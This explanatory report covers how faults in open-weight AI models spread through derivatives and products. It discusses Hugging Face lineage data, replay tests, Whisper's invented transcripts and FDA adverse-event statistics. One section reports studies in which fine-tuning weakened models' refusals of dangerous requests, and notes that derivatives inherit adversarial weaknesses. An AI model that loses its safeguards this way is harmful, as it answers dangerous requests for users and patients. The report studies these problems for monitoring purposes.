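# Tracking harms from an open-weight AI model through the products built on it

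## How one open model spreads into many products

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces for a given input. Alibaba, Google, Meta, IBM and many smaller organisations release open-weight models, and other people build on them. The company that trained a closed model usually controls how it runs. Customers send requests over the internet, and if the company finds a fault, it can replace the model for all of them at once. The developer of an open-weight model, meaning the organisation that trained it and released the weights, cannot replace every copy this way because most copies run on machines it does not control or know about.

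A fault in a released model can persist in what others build from it, and is then called an inherited fault. Suppose a model tends to misread the decimal point in a drug dose. Two firms build products on it, one for hospitals and one for veterinary clinics, and both products make the mistake. The hospitals and the vets have no reason to share error reports, so whether anyone connects the two failures depends largely on lineage, the record of which model came from which.

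### From base model to product

A base model is a released model that others start from, and a derivative is a model made from it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of five years of model downloads, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) count a model as a derivative only if it reuses and changes another model's weights, not if it copies only the architecture or code. There are four common ways to make a derivative. Fine-tuning continues the training on more examples, often from a single field such as law or medicine. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory. An adapter is a small module of additional weights trained and attached to the base model, whose own weights stay unchanged. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.

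People also apply these methods on top of each other. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, 7% of downloads went to models that had gone through at least two rounds of derivation.

In a hypothetical but typical case, a developer trains a model and puts the weights on Hugging Face, the hosting platform. A volunteer quantizes the model and uploads the smaller version. A software firm, the product maker, fine-tunes that version on medical notes and sells a program that drafts discharge letters. A hospital, the deployer, buys the program and uses it on its wards.

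The hospital is closest to any harm because it has the letters, the patients and the complaints, but it may know the program only by its brand name. The product maker knows which file it downloaded and hears from its own customers, but not from those of a competitor that started from the same file. It also usually cannot inspect the base model's training data. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% by 2025.

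The hosting platform has a log of downloads and whatever description the uploader supplied, but it can't see what happens to the file afterwards. The developer knows the most about how the model was made and is best placed to repair it, but ordinarily gets only a download count from the platform. A developer can learn more by "gating" a model, which often means that users must share their username and email address before they download it, as Meta does with its Llama models. But gated models made up only a little over 3.6% of downloads in the same study, and in the hospital example the developer would at best have the volunteer's address, since the software firm took its copy from the volunteer's page.

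Three accounts that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of recent downloads. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community alone had 16.4% of downloads, more than the combined share of the official pages of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the leading Chinese model families. A developer that posts a warning only on its own page will therefore miss many of the people running its model.

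### What the family trees record

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) give the fullest map of these relationships in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face, along with every available model card, the page that documents a model.

The map is built from base-model tags. Each model on the platform has a list of short machine-readable tags for things like its licence and languages, and the base-model tag gives the kind of relationship and the identifier of the parent model. A fine-tuned version of a Qwen model, for example, should have a tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the name of that Qwen model. You can follow the tags down from a base model to get its family tree, or up from a derivative to find its ancestors. A merged model has several parents, so a fault in it could have come from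 any of them. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, counted 3.02 million recorded links in the same dataset.

The tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contained the model IBM released and 146 derivatives, many of them by outside developers. Eighteen of the derivatives came directly from the base model, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, and one had far more than the other. The tree ran to five generations. If IBM discovered a fault in Granite 3.1, it could use the tags to find 146 models to check, most of them descended from a single intermediate model that IBM may have had no part in making. Other trees are much larger, and a few reach nearly 40 generations.

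Laufer and colleagues also examined documentation and found that about 67% of all models had a model card. Cards were missing mainly among models with no recorded relatives, so nearly every model within the trees had one, but their quality fell with each step from parent to child. A parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A product maker that reads only the card of the derivative it downloads may therefore never see a limitation that the original developer described.

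Licences also changed in 15% of some 320,000 parent–child links, mostly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache-2.0 or MIT, two standard licences without such terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and behavioural pressures towards openness outweigh the fear of legal enforcement. That may be so, but the data would look much the same if many uploaders simply picked the most familiar licence from a menu. Whatever the reason, a licence clause that requires people to pass on safety notices is only useful if they keep that clause when they license their derivatives.

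The larger problem is that the trees contain only relationships that somebody logged on Hugging Face, so this public record largely omits the products built on the models. If a firm downloads a model, fine-tunes it on its own servers and sells the result to a hospital, neither the firm nor the hospital appears in the trees.

The record also has gaps before that point. Longpre and colleagues had to pay trained annotators to work out derivations for the most popular models, because the platform's metadata often lacked them. Cebrian found that about 60% of models that handle both images and text had no recorded parent, even though many models of this type reuse an existing language model. Some of the 60% will be new work, but the tags don't show how many. Links between different sizes of the same model can also be missing. Laufer and colleagues treat the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter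 versions of Qwen1.5 as unrelated, because Alibaba released each as a base model. A fault from training data shared by both would therefore appear in two unconnected trees.

### How far the leading models reach

Hugging Face's catalogue has grown since the July 2025 snapshot to more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the platform's autumn figures. Users added about 2 million repositories of all kinds, including datasets and small applications, in the first ten months of 2026. In September, roughly one in seven new repositories came from client software that identified itself as an AI agent.

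Very few of these models matter for tracing harm. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on Hugging Face's August 2026 report, states that 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads and that 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. An investigator with limited time could start with a short list of base models and their most popular derivatives. Because downloads are so concentrated, a fault in one of those base models would reach a great many products.

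Alibaba's Qwen family is now the most common starting point for derivative models. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes the derivative counts from Hugging Face's August report, and CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives the report's download counts.

| Hugging Face figures, August 2026 | Qwen | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives on the platform | 151,448 | 82,506 | about 58,000 |
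| Downloads during 2026 | about 2.045 billion | about 418 million | about 227 million |

Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, and by the end of November the total had passed 170,000. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded format conversions. By that count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Any list of the models most worth watching will need regular revision, and products built in 2024 may still run on a model family that newer projects have largely abandoned.

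A vendor's nationality is a poor guide to where its model came from. Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, as 华尔街见闻 also reports. Some were fine-tuned versions, and others were only converted to run on particular chips.

Larger published totals measure different things. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, cites Alibaba's figures of more than 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivatives. The download total includes platforms besides Hugging Face, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. Rai gives it as the total for six months, whereas CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, describes it as cumulative. The derivative count is about twice what Hugging Face found on its own site in the same month, and Alibaba's figure came without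 a comparable breakdown.

These numbers don't count products or people. Lambert and Brand explain that downloads can overstate or understate use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so automated tests and bots inflate the total. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, fetches a small, outdated Meta model every time its developers' automated tests run, and hardly anybody uses that model for anything else. But a company can also download a model once and serve it to a very large number of customers from its own machines, and cloud providers keep their own copies. Hugging Face (2026) reports that over 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on the platform and that start-ups frequently use open models as default components, but an account doesn't show that a company has built a product, and the platform has no list of products. So even when people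 report harms, nobody can calculate a rate, because the number of people exposed to the model is unknown.

### What it takes to deal with a shared fault

Somebody first has to detect the fault, which means noticing that a failure recurs and that it comes from the model rather than, say, the product maker's own software. They then have to report it somewhere that also receives reports about other products. Next, someone has to trace the fault up to the base model and back down to the other products that contain it. The developer can then release repaired weights, but it cannot withdraw every copy of the old ones, so each product maker has to make the change in its own product. The last step is to warn users, though for a dangerous fault the warning may have to go out well before a correction exists.

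Medicine, car manufacturing and software security already have tools for parts of this work. An adverse-event database collects reports of harms and malfunctions associated with a product, whether or not the product caused them, so that analysts can find patterns no single hospital would notice. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. An AI version that includes the base model would let an investigator trace a faulty model to the products built on it, provided that product makers fill in the relevant fields. A recall removes or corrects a product already in use and notifies those who have it.

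## How a fault inherited from the model is detected

When a clinician finds a wrong dose in a discharge letter, the letter alone doesn't show where the mistake came from. The base model may have had the fault when its developer released it. Someone may have introduced it while modifying the model, such as by fine-tuning it on notes that contained errors or by quantizing it too coarsely. Or the model may be sound and the fault may lie in the product built on it. A prompt might specify the wrong unit for doses, a retrieval system (software that looks up documents for the model to read) might fetch another patient's record, or the interface might cut off the last digit.

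A fault's origin determines who else is at risk, because one inherited from the model can also appear in other firms' products, while one caused by a firm's badly worded prompt affects only that firm's customers.

### The replay test

An investigator can find the origin of a fault by rerunning the input that triggered it. In the discharge-letter case, that means running the same medical note many times through the developer's original model, the volunteer's quantized version, the software firm's fine-tuned version and the finished program, then comparing how often each gets the dose wrong.

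The repetition is necessary because a model can give different outputs for the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists this variability among the barriers to monitoring AI products. A few runs without a fault are weak evidence that the fault is absent. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, 50 runs have a 36% chance of missing it, and about 150 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

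The table gives made-up results for 500 runs of each version, leaving out the quantized one for simplicity.

| Wrong doses: base model | Wrong doses: fine-tuned model | Wrong doses: finished program | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 19 | Base model |
| 0 | 21 | 20 | Fine-tuning |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | Product around the model |
| 20 | 21 | 1 | Base model, but the product catches most errors |

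In the last row, the product maker's filter works, so the maker may never notice the fault. A competitor that uses the same base model without a filter would pass nearly all the errors on to its customers.

For a fair comparison, the investigator should change only one thing at a time. A product adds its own instructions and documents to what the clinician types before sending it to the model. If the investigator gives the base model only the clinician's note, a difference in results could come from the missing instructions or documents.

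### Which records have to survive

None of this is possible unless someone kept the input. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to reconstruct a failure. The paper is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, but most of the list also applies to simpler products.

The product maker should log everything that went into the model, including the maker's standing instructions, the user's text and any retrieved documents. It should also log the model's output and what each other component did, since a filter or formatting script can introduce an error after the model has finished. The investigator also needs the exact version of the model and of the software around it, a log of changes to both, and the settings. Two important settings are the temperature, which controls how random the choice of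 each word is, and the random seed, the number from which that randomness starts.

A hash would identify a version of open weights better than the model's name, which is too imprecise because many slightly different copies can share it. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anything in the file changes.

Deciding how long to keep these records is harder. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer once an investigation starts or where failures would be more severe. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days would be too short for a dosing error discovered at a three-month check-up. But medical logs contain a lot of personal information, so a hospital has good reason not to keep them forever.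 Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs, while the company keeps the full version for investigators who request it.

Even a company that keeps all its records may struggle to combine them. Participants in NIST's workshops described fragmented logging, where the parts of an AI system run on separate machines and each keeps its own logs. If nobody can match the retrieval system's logs to the model's, the investigator can't reconstruct what the model was given.

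### Whisper and the missing audio

OpenAI released Whisper, an open-weight speech recogniser, in September 2022. It transcribes most speech accurately, but sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened by running 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's hosted version in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group.

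The researchers found the fault by running the same audio through Whisper twice. In one recording the speaker only mentioned picking up bread and peanut butter. The first transcript added softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added dipping sticks in egg wash. They used software to flag recordings where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, and then checked those by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the total. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, probably because people with aphasia pause for longer and Whisper tends to fill silence with words. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false web address.

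The outputs varied even though the temperature was set to zero throughout, which should make them nearly repeatable. The method also misses any invented text that is the same in both runs, so 1.4% is probably too low. Later work suggests that this gap matters, because Whisper repeatedly produces certain phrases over noise, such as "thank you for watching". *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the most common ones so that others could filter them out.

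Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. So the problem lay with Whisper rather than with audio that was impossible to transcribe. The comparison favours the competitors, though, because the researchers had picked these recordings for Whisper's failures.

In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced invented text. In the spring, 312 of the 374 transcripts of those recordings had contained invented text, so the drop is much too large to be luck. The researchers credit updates that OpenAI made in late November. But they tested only OpenAI's hosted version, so the result doesn't show how many people running their own copies had made any change.

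By then Whisper was already in use in medicine. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, October 2024), an Associated Press investigation, reported that Nabla had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language and built it into a tool that transcribes and summarises doctors' appointments. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. Whisper was also available through Oracle's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

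Nabla's tool erased the original audio for what the company called "data safety reasons". Nabla said it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. The clinician's review relies on remembering what the patient said. If a strange drug name turned up in a note a month later, nobody could replay the appointment to check whether the patient had mentioned it.

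The Associated Press report gives no error rate for Nabla's tool, and the 1.4% from *Careless Whisper* can't be used instead, because fine-tuning and Nabla's own safeguards could have raised or lowered the rate. Nabla could have measured the rate on new recordings made with patients' consent, but that wouldn't have shown which of the 7 million existing notes contained invented sentences.

Some users Burke and Schellmann interviewed described much higher rates. One researcher who studied public meetings found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts. Much of the gap may come from the length of the recordings, which is needed to interpret any rate per transcript. The clips in *Careless Whisper* averaged 10 seconds, and if each 10-second stretch has a 1.4% chance of an invention, a ten-minute recording has a 57% chance of containing at least one.

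### Replaying Whisper and its derivatives

These figures date from 2023 and 2024, but the fault is still present in the weights people download. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that one version, large-v3, still gets about 4.6 million downloads a month. Zolkepli also ran something close to a replay test, giving the same clips to three of OpenAI's Whisper models and to two versions that the Malaysian group Mesolitica had fine-tuned for Malay. Mesolitica had included audio without speech in its training data to teach the models to produce no text when nobody is speaking. The table pairs each fine-tuned model with its base model.

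| Clips with no speech for which the model wrote words | Whisper large-v2 | Malay version of large-v2 | Whisper turbo | Malay version of turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (42 clips) | 85.7% | 35.7% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Music (600 clips) | 98.7% | 69.7% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Other sounds (1,168 clips) | 98.8% | 76.0% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

The fault clearly comes from the base models, and fine-tuning reduced it without removing it. But fine-tuning also caused other errors. The Malay version of turbo completely left out repeated speech in 58% of the clips that contained it, and its error rate on clear English rose from 3.5% to 10.6%. An investigator who tested only for invented text would have judged this model a success. Each fault needs its own replay because a modification that reduces one can make another worse.

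Two products with identical weights could also have different failure rates if they run the model with different software. OpenAI's own code for Whisper has several checks that can catch invented text, including a threshold for deciding that a clip contains no speech. According to Zolkepli, the program vLLM doesn't offer these settings.

Investigators also have to agree on what counts as a failure. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) put the rate at 86.88% on their own test clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of the silent clips, or 100% if a lone full stop counted as a failure. Two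 hospitals can't tell from their rates whether they have the same problem unless they use the same clips and definition.

Outside researchers have found several ways to reduce the fault. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a modified model that invents text on non-speech audio over 80% less often. Aparin and colleagues cut the rate they measured for large-v3 to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs. Zolkepli's best fine-tuned version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recognised short spoken phrases better than large-v3 did.

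Whisper's faults might also spread without its weights. Developers often train new speech recognisers on transcripts produced by Whisper, after filtering out the obviously invented ones. Zolkepli argues that this leaves the new model with no examples of silence paired with an empty transcript, so it can't learn to output nothing when there is no speech. The evidence is mixed, since *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, which was trained on Whisper's transcripts, invents less text than the original on long recordings. If a new model picks up a fault this way and reuses none of Whisper's weights, a family tree of derivatives won't show the connection.

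### Models that give the same wrong answer

If several products fail on the same input, a shared base model is an obvious possible cause. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from random guessing.

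Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. This is only indirect evidence about inherited faults, because two models can share an architecture (the design of the network) without sharing any weights. Two of Meta's Llama models are a closer case, because one, which handles images, appears to be based on the other, which is text-only. On a second set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

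The same mistake in two products doesn't prove that they share a base model. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. There may be an undisclosed link, but investigators would have to look for it with other methods, such as fingerprints.

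A replay test should include at least one accurate model from an unrelated family. If that model also fails, the input may simply be hard or ambiguous. If it succeeds while the base model and its derivatives fail, the evidence for an inherited fault is much stronger. Koenecke and colleagues ran a similar test when they gave the recordings that Whisper transcribed worst to competing systems.

Shared errors can also do harm that no single company would notice, because each would see only its own rejections. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people independently.

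### When fine-tuning causes the fault

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for instructions on making illegal drugs. Later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new training data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which this happened after training on general instructions and primary-school maths problems.

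In *SafeTune* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on a medical exam barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%. A product maker that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, found a similar decline in safety in two models that their makers had fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3. The smaller one scored 4.50, against 5.60 for its base model, and the larger one scored 4.85, against 6.40 for its base model.

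Other results are weaker or point the other way. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the base model. With so few pairs, that difference could be chance. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made three model families less safe but consistently made a fourth, UltraMedical, safer. Because the effect varies, a product maker can't assume that the original safety training survived fine-tuning.

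Inherited faults are harder to identify because several products built on one model can share a fault that the model itself doesn't have. For example, five medical products might all start answering dangerous questions that their base model reliably refuses, because each firm weakened the model in the same way. The replay test would show this, because the base model would pass and all five products would fail. The developer should still hear about the problem. It can't repair the five products by releasing new weights, but it could warn others that its model loses its safeguards easily and tell them what to test after fine-tuning.

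Fine-tuned models also tend to inherit adversarial weaknesses (vulnerabilities to inputs crafted to make a model misbehave) from their base model, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026).

### What the developer can still see

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can still learn about failures in copies it cannot see. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. It describes monitoring after release as still "methodologically underdeveloped", an admission that is more telling because Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release.

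Many developers also offer a hosted version of their model, where they can see requests and complaints directly. If users of the hosted version report wrong doses, the developer can replay those requests on the released weights to check whether downloaded copies have the same fault. Detection can also start before the weights are released. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it to more users over the internet, and published the weights only after safety testing. If a fault turns up during those stages, the developer can still fix it in every copy. But the hosted version may have filters that the downloaded weights lack, and its users may never try the tasks for which a hospital or a bank would fine-tune the model.

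The developer can also test public derivatives by following the tags on Hugging Face to the most popular ones and running the same set of inputs on each. This takes a lot of work. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models and, after filtering and reading the documentation, evaluated 14 models from two of the families. A developer could automate more of this but would still miss every derivative that a company keeps on its own servers.

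The developer depends on other people to report what went wrong with those private copies. Tse and colleagues recommend feedback channels and a shared early-warning system across the organisations that build and use open models. NIST's report, which draws on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants in total and a review of 87 papers, describes the sharing of information about AI failures as immature. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and saw few incentives to report anything. Privacy law and confidentiality agreements with customers can also stop a company from sharing its logs.

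Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published arguments, so their report can't show how common each problem is. They also list who should do the monitoring as an unresolved question.

Even with good logs and willing companies, someone has to suspect a fault before they will run a replay test. Suppose an inherited fault puts a wrong dose in one of every 100,000 discharge letters, and 50 hospitals each produce 20,000 letters a year. The fault would cause about ten wrong doses a year, but roughly 41 of the hospitals would see none, and most of the rest would see one and could easily take it for a one-off mistake. Somebody would notice the pattern only if they pooled the reports and looked for a statistical signal.

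## How medical adverse-event databases find a signal

Medical regulators have pooled adverse-event reports for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built one database for drugs, FAERS (the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System), and another for medical devices, MAUDE (the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database). The FDA has processed about 6 million reports a year across seven such systems. More than two million a year concern devices, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*.

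Analysts use statistics to search these reports for signals, which are patterns strong enough to justify investigating a possible cause.

### Who has to report

Suppose the program that drafts discharge letters counts as a medical device, and a wrong dose puts a patient in intensive care. The hospital must report the injury to the manufacturer, which here is the product maker. If the patient dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA. Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to both the manufacturer and the FDA, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. Clinicians and patients can report too, but according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, they don't have to.

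*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the manufacturer's reporting duties, which are the broadest. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. A malfunction can therefore count even if a nurse catches it in time. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

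More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs professionals. The database therefore relies on companies to report problems with their own products, and on customers to tell those companies. Many reports arrive late. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late or with missing, invalid* describes a study of more than 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them late, and over two-thirds of those came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Many others had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time.

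Drug companies must also send the FDA their safety reports, in a standard electronic format, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

The hospital reports to the product maker, and the product maker reports to the FDA. Unless the product maker also tells the developer of the base model, the developer would have to find the report in the public database.

### What a report records

For drugs, FAERS follows an international format, and the FDA codes each event using a standard medical dictionary called MedDRA. If one patient writes "threw up" and another writes "was sick twice", a coder can code both reports as "vomiting" so that software can count them together.

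A device report contains the brand name, the manufacturer, the type of device, the date, the reporter's occupation and a written account of what happened. The submitter also chooses codes for the device problem and its effect on the patient. The "model number" field is for the number on the device's label. The FDA lists no MAUDE field for the AI model or other software components inside the device.

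A manufacturer could name the AI model in its written account. But the FDA removes trade secrets before it publishes a report, and it gives a product's composition as an example of what it may black out. So the FDA might know which model was involved while outside researchers, other product makers and the model's developer do not.

The codes can also split up reports of the same fault. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts device problems using an international scheme with separate categories for software, output and usage. If three manufacturers' products all invent text, one manufacturer might report a software problem, another a wrong output, and the third a usage problem, blaming the clinician for not checking the note.

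Analysts also have to remove duplicates. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's files will contain four records of it. Analysts can look for records that match on details such as the date, the product and the patient's age, and keep one. Follow-up reports are easier to match because they have the same key as the original report.

The opposite problem arises when one report covers many events. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of these summary reports in *The BMJ*. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended a programme that let manufacturers submit quarterly spreadsheets in place of individual reports, but it continued to allow summary reports through undisclosed exemptions. About 11% of the summary reports were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which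 hid nearly 12,000 events. In 38% of them, the manufacturer had chosen "insufficient information" as the device problem. A statistical search for invented text would miss those reports even if every one of them involved invented text.

### The 2026 merger

The FDA began merging its adverse-event databases in 2026. It launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. AEMS immediately replaced FAERS and the systems for animal drugs and foods, and it also displays vaccine reports. The FDA now publishes these reports in real time instead of quarterly.

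The FDA planned to replace MAUDE by the end of May, but this seems to have taken longer. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing from May, still described device data as yet to be added. In late July, the FDA was still running the old MAUDE search page and still stating on its download page that MAUDE data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026.

A single system will make it easier to search across types of product. But the merger doesn't by itself add a field for the AI model, so an investigator could search every device report and still be unable to identify the products that share a model.

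### Disproportionality analysis

Reporting databases don't record how many people used a product, so analysts can't use them alone to calculate the rate of harm among users. Disproportionality analysis instead compares reports only with other reports, to check whether a particular event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of all other products'.

A hypothetical database holds 10,000 reports about AI products. Of these, 400 concern products built on a model called M, and 40 of those 400 describe invented text. Of the other 9,600 reports, 192 describe invented text.

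| | Invented text | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products built on M | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
| All other products | c = 192 | d = 9,408 | 9,600 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first group's share divided by the second group's:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Invented text accounts for 10% of the reports on M's products and 2% of the rest, so the ratio is 5.

A common screening rule flags a product-event pair if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least 3 cases, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what you would expect if the product and the event were unrelated. If invented text were equally common in all reports, M's products would have about 9 cases, but they have 40. Chi-squared is about 108, far above the threshold, so the rule flags M.

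Chance alone would produce a chi-squared of 4 or more a little less than 5% of the time, so an agency that screens thousands of combinations will get many false alarms. The minimum of three cases removes some of them, but one wrong dose can look like three cases if a hospital, an importer and a manufacturer all report it. Regulators also use Bayesian versions of the calculation, which pull a ratio towards 1 when it comes from only a few reports.

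### When the reports don't name the model

The example assumed that every report on M's products named M. Suppose instead that reports name only the product, as in MAUDE. M is inside 40 products, and each has ten reports, including one that describes invented text. An analyst who doesn't know about M has to test each product separately.

| What the analyst can group together | Cases / reports | Ratio | Chi-squared | Passes the rule? |
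|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 products | 40 / 400 | 5.0 | 108 | Yes |
| One product at a time | 1 / 10 | 4.3 | 2.6 | No |
| The 10 products that declare M | 10 / 100 | 4.5 | 26 | Yes |
| Only 3 products that declare M | 3 / 30 | 4.4 | 7.8 | Yes, barely |

The database contains all 40 cases, but no single product passes. Each product's ratio is well above 2, but each has only one case, which is too few.

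If a quarter of the products declare that they contain M, the analyst can combine those ten and detect the signal. The ratio falls only from 5 to about 4.5, because the other 30 cases are now in the comparison group and raise its rate from 2% to about 2.2%. Even three declared products would be enough, but not if they had one case fewer in total.

So an investigator doesn't need a complete list of products to discover that M has a fault. But 30 affected products would still be unidentified. If the FDA published a warning that named M, makers who knew their product contained M might recognise the problem. Otherwise, an investigator would have to find the products another way, such as by testing how they behave.

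Partial disclosure works less well for a very popular model. Suppose products built on M account for 6,000 of the 10,000 reports, and the rates of invented text are the same as before. With full disclosure, the ratio is still 5. If only a quarter of the reports on M's products can be linked to M, the other 4,500 go into the comparison group, even though those products have the same fault. The comparison group's rate of invented text rises to 6.2%, the ratio drops to 1.6, and M no longer passes.

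This could happen with the models that matter most, such as Alibaba's Qwen family, which most new derivatives are built on. Qwen's share of derivatives may not match its share of products, but an analyst who compared declared Qwen products with all other products might be comparing them largely with undeclared Qwen products. Comparing them with products that declare a different base model would be better, but it requires the makers of those products to disclose that model too.

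The firms that declare a model may also be unusual. If they are the most careful, they might filter out most of the invented text, and M would look safer than it is in the undeclared products. They might also report harms more diligently, which would make M look more dangerous.

### Ingredients and suffixes

Drug databases already record the active ingredient, which is similar to recording the base model behind an AI product. Analysts can use it to group reports about the same generic drug, even when many companies sell it under different brand names. If the drug damages the liver, cases involving a dozen manufacturers' products count towards the same signal.

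Biologic drugs, such as antibodies, create the reverse problem, because different companies' products can share a name. Manufacturers make these drugs in living cells, so each company's version is highly similar to the others but not identical. If every report gave only the shared name, a fault in one company's manufacturing could go unnoticed among reports about the other versions.

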